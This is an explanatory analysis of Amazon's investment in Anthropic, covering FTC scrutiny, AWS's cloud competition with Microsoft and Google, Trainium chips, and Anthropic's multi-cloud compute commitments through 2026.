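The FTC's inquiry, opened in January 2024, was a study, not a lawsuit or merger review. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. The FTC did not assess whether the investment's effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", which it would have had to show to block or undo the investment under US merger law.

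In a January 2025 report, FTC staff raised three main concerns about partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. The partnerships could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other developers to obtain, make it more expensive for the AI companies to change cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. These were possible harms, and the FTC neither found that Amazon had broken the law nor cleared the investment.

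Lina Khan chaired the FTC when it opened the inquiry. In the week of the listing, she told the news site Axios that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about, Lichtenberg reports.

During the UK inquiry in 2024, the companies had responded to the charge that Amazon controlled Anthropic. Amazon said that it had no board seat or decision-making power at Anthropic and that Anthropic was free to work with other providers. Anthropic said that it was independent and that its investors did not limit its choice of partners. Khan's criticism is about conflicts of interest, which can exist without control, and Anthropic's prospectus supports her on that point.

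## Did the investment strengthen Amazon against Microsoft and Google?

In March 2024 Amazon had the largest cloud business of the three companies and the weakest AI models of its own. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service, and press reports put its investment in OpenAI at about $13 billion. Google had developed Gemini, a leading family of models, and was also backing Anthropic. It had invested $500 million in October 2023 and committed another $1.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Bets $2 Billion, Inks Cloud Deal With Startup Anthropic* (2023).

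Amazon did not present its own models, called Titan, as rivals to the best. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2024) called the Claude 3 models "the best performing models in the world right now". The new Titan models it listed generated images or helped software search text.

| Company | Leading models it sold | Investment in an outside developer | Cloud growth, first quarter of 2024 | Cloud market share |
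|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Claude | $4 billion in Anthropic | 17% | 31% |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's GPT models | About $13 billion in OpenAI | 31% | 25% |
| Google | Gemini | Up to $2 billion in Anthropic, under the October 2023 deal | 28% | 11% |

The growth rates come from Canalys' *Global cloud spending grows 21% in Q1 2024*, and the market shares are Synergy Research Group estimates in TechSpot's *The big three cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google*. Amazon paid for the second note four days before the quarter ended, so these figures describe Amazon's starting position rather than the payment's effect.

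A large business can grow by a lower percentage than a smaller one and still add more revenue. AWS's revenue rose by about $3.6 billion over the year to $25.0 billion, while Google Cloud's rose by $2.1 billion (Alphabet, 2024). Microsoft did not publish Azure's revenue in dollars at the time, but a quarter of a $76 billion market is about $19 billion, and growing 31% to reach that would have added roughly $4.5 billion. So Microsoft was probably gaining on Amazon in dollars too.

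AI explains only part of the gap between Azure's growth and AWS's. Microsoft (2024) told investors that AI services contributed 7 of Azure's 31 percentage points of growth. The other 24 points would still have exceeded AWS's growth. AI may have had a larger indirect effect, since more than half of Azure's AI customers also used Microsoft's data and analytics tools.

### How Claude could help AWS

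Claude could protect AWS's existing business even if it brought in few new customers. Suppose an insurer keeps its records on AWS and wants an AI model to read claims. If Bedrock offers a good enough model, the insurer can use it through its existing account, and AWS earns a fee on top of what it already charges for storage and databases. If the only good model is on Azure, the insurer may send the new work there and eventually move its records as well.

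Anthropic also pays AWS for the computing it uses to train and run its models. AWS can earn this money even when a customer buys Claude directly from Anthropic instead of through Bedrock.

The benefit to Trainium is less direct. Nvidia's hold on AI computing comes partly from CUDA, the programming tools that most AI developers use, and moving to another chip means rewriting software. A developer as skilled as Anthropic can find faults in a new chip and help fix them. If it then trains a leading model on Trainium, other customers have some evidence that the switch is worth making. Amazon executives claimed that the chips could cut training costs by up to half compared with Nvidia's, according to *AI Power Couple Recommits*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board.

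### What the second payment added

The September 2023 agreement had already set the cloud, Bedrock and chip terms, and Amazon announced no new commercial rights when it paid the $2.75 billion. Any competitive advantage from the payment had to come from Anthropic spending the money on better models and more computing power, or from goodwill in later negotiations.

Anthropic could probably have raised much of the $2.75 billion elsewhere. Other investors were paying well above Amazon's likely conversion price in March 2024, but their purchases totaled far less, so replacing the whole sum might have taken longer. Even if Amazon had let its option lapse, Bedrock would most likely have received the next Claude models.

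Anthropic's promise to use Amazon's chips also took time to produce results. Amazon listed Anthropic as a user of Trainium and Inferentia in April 2024, yet *AI Power Couple Recommits* cites a report that Anthropic had been running Claude on Nvidia hardware until November 2024. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic used Amazon's chips for only a small part of its work. That November, Anthropic again agreed to train and run its models on Amazon's chips, alongside a new $4 billion investment from Amazon.

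### The sceptics of 2024

The day after the payment, Goldman argued in *Why Amazon's multi-billion dollar AI alliance with Anthropic isn't the game-changer* (Fortune, 2024) that the deal showed how vulnerable Amazon had become. She thought the partnership was necessary and useful for Amazon, but doubted it would keep AWS ahead.

Her main reason was that Google was also an Anthropic partner, so Claude would not set Amazon apart. Music Business Worldwide relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had signed a multiyear Google Cloud contract worth more than $3 billion, more than Google was promising to invest. Microsoft had a stronger position with OpenAI, because in March 2024 Azure was the only large cloud selling OpenAI's models.

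This is a good argument that Claude would not pull customers away from Google, but a weaker one against the investment as a whole, because a model that both AWS and Google sell can still keep an AWS customer from leaving for Azure.

Goldman also quoted Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who doubted that customers would adopt Amazon's chips. "Everyone builds on CUDA," Woo said, and asking customers to rearrange their software was "a huge ask". She compared Amazon's late-2023 AI announcements to an engine, a wheel and a pane of glass, and said Microsoft had come out with a Rolls-Royce. She said the investment looked like "a little bit of a desperation call", but thought AWS could recover.

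Goldman wrote that Amazon, a laggard in generative AI, "really needs" Anthropic's models. But Microsoft also depended on another company's models, while Google did not. Unlike Amazon, Microsoft had widely used office products to put them in. By April 2024, nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 used its Copilot assistant.

### Does the money come back as revenue?

Another objection applies to any cloud company that invests in a customer. Amazon gives Anthropic money, Anthropic spends some of it on AWS, and Amazon reports that spending as revenue. AWS's growth then appears to come from outside demand, even though Amazon is paying for part of it.

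The investment could have had a noticeable but limited effect on AWS's growth in 2024. AWS's sales were running at $100 billion a year, so if Anthropic had spent the entire $2.75 billion on AWS within twelve months, it would have added a little under 3 percentage points to growth. Growth would have slowed the following year unless Anthropic found other money to keep spending.

The revenue is genuine, because AWS supplies the computing and Amazon owns a claim on Anthropic, but Anthropic's accounts show that the ultimate source of the money changed over time. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, so investors must have covered at least half of the bill. In the first half of 2026, the same costs were 55% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue, so customers could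 cover them.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held all but about $10 billion of it, so since its founding it has spent only about $10 billion more than its business brought in. Amazon's $18 billion of investment is also just 16% of the $110 billion that Anthropic must now spend with Amazon. The objection was therefore fair in 2024 and for some time afterwards, but it explains little of Anthropic's spending in 2026.

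Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic is bound to its cloud contracts while its own customers can leave at any time. Amazon shares this risk because Anthropic's minimum commitment is about 19% of the $578 billion in services that customers have contracted for but AWS has yet to deliver.

### What happened by late 2026

The sceptics were right about exclusivity. By April 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on all three major clouds, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had also spread its computing contracts among all three companies. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, sets out the minimum it must pay each of them, whether or not it uses the capacity:

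| Supplier | Signed | Period | Minimum | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | March 2026 | April 2026 to July 2033 | $121.3 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | April 2026 | May 2026 to April 2036 | $110.0 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | November 2026 to June 2033 | $44.9 billion | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Google is larger than its commitment to Amazon and falls due sooner. It excludes additional chip capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. If Anthropic spent only these minimums, spread evenly over time, its spending would equal about 13% of Google Cloud's current revenue but only 6% of AWS's. Actual spending will be uneven and may be higher, but Anthropic has probably become more important to Google's cloud than to Amazon's, relative to their size.

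Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it would also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Lichtenberg lists it among the buyers in the $26 billion private share sale that accompanied the stock market listing.

AWS itself is growing much faster than in 2024. Its sales rose 39% in the third quarter of 2026, to $46.0 billion, which Amazon (2026) described as its fastest growth in nearly five years. Its competitors grew faster still, as Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, shows:

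| Company | Sales growth, third quarter of 2026 | Sales added over the year | Market share | Change in share since early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 39% | $13.0 billion | 26% | Down 5 points |
| Microsoft | 48% | $10.8 billion | 19% | Down 6 points |
| Google | 103% | $15.5 billion | 16% | Up 5 points |

Amazon's lead over Microsoft in market share barely changed, from 6 points to 7, while its lead over Google halved, from 20 points to 10. AWS's growth also fell further behind that of the whole market, which grew 21% in early 2024 and 55% in the third quarter of 2026. *谷歌云逼近微软Azure* (鲍), a Chinese report on the results, points out that Google's growth includes AI chip systems sold for use in customers' own data centres, which makes the figure a little flattering.

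Claude became popular with cloud customers. Cloud marketplaces, where customers buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts, produced 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026. The share may have peaked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives 48% for the first half of 2026, so the nine-month figure implies a fall to about 40% in the third quarter.

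Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much of this went through Amazon. But Amazon reported in April 2026 that more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on AWS, whereas two years earlier it had counted only "tens of thousands" of organisations using Bedrock for any model. The three cloud companies' combined fees on Claude rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Even if Amazon had received the entire increase, it would have been small beside the $46 billion that AWS now earns in a quarter.

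Woo's doubts about Amazon's chips look the most mistaken. Amazon's revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton, its general-purpose processor, grew more than twentyfold in a year, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on Amazon's October earnings call. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside AWS in late 2027 because customers keep asking for it. The growth figure combines both chips and doesn't show how much came from Trainium, or how much came from Anthropic's own contract. Woo could still be right that smaller customers find switching to Amazon's chips too much work.

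Amazon has dealt with its dependence on Claude mainly by selling models from more companies. Bedrock now offers OpenAI's GPT-6 models, along with models from Moonshot AI and SpaceXAI. Jassy expects there to be six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years, and he expects most companies to use several of them. Spending on Bedrock by Fortune 500 companies grew nearly sevenfold in a year, but Bedrock also sells OpenAI's models, so nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of that growth came from Claude.

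### Later deals and the March 2024 payment

Very little of this commercial record comes directly from the second tranche. Anthropic presumably spent some of the $2.75 billion on AWS, and the money helped pay for the models that followed Claude 3. In November 2024, Anthropic made AWS its primary partner for training models and agreed to help develop the software for Amazon's chips. The $110 billion commitment was part of the April 2026 deal, and OpenAI's arrival on Bedrock was unrelated to the Anthropic notes.

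The March payment could still have mattered if it made Anthropic more willing to sign the later deals. A rough comparison with Google and Microsoft suggests that early investment was not essential. By October 2025 Google had invested only about $3 billion in Anthropic, while Amazon had pledged $8 billion, according to Stocktwits' *Google, Anthropic announce cloud deal worth tens of billions*. Google still won that large contract, and Amazon's shares slipped on news of the talks. Microsoft won its own contract the following month without having been an early backer.

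The contracts seem more closely tied to new investments than to earlier ones. Microsoft announced its investment together with its cloud deal, and Amazon invested $5 billion when Anthropic made its $110 billion commitment. Google got the option to buy $10 billion of stock in the same month as its hosting agreement. Anthropic's commitments across all its suppliers also came to $895.4 billion. It needed so much computing that it would probably have bought a great deal from AWS whoever its early investors were.

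Amazon's best claim to a lasting advantage is the engineering work on Trainium, which takes years and could not have been bought by a competitor in 2026. That work began under the 2023 agreement, so the second payment helped only to the extent that withholding it would have damaged Amazon's relationship with Anthropic or left Anthropic short of money.
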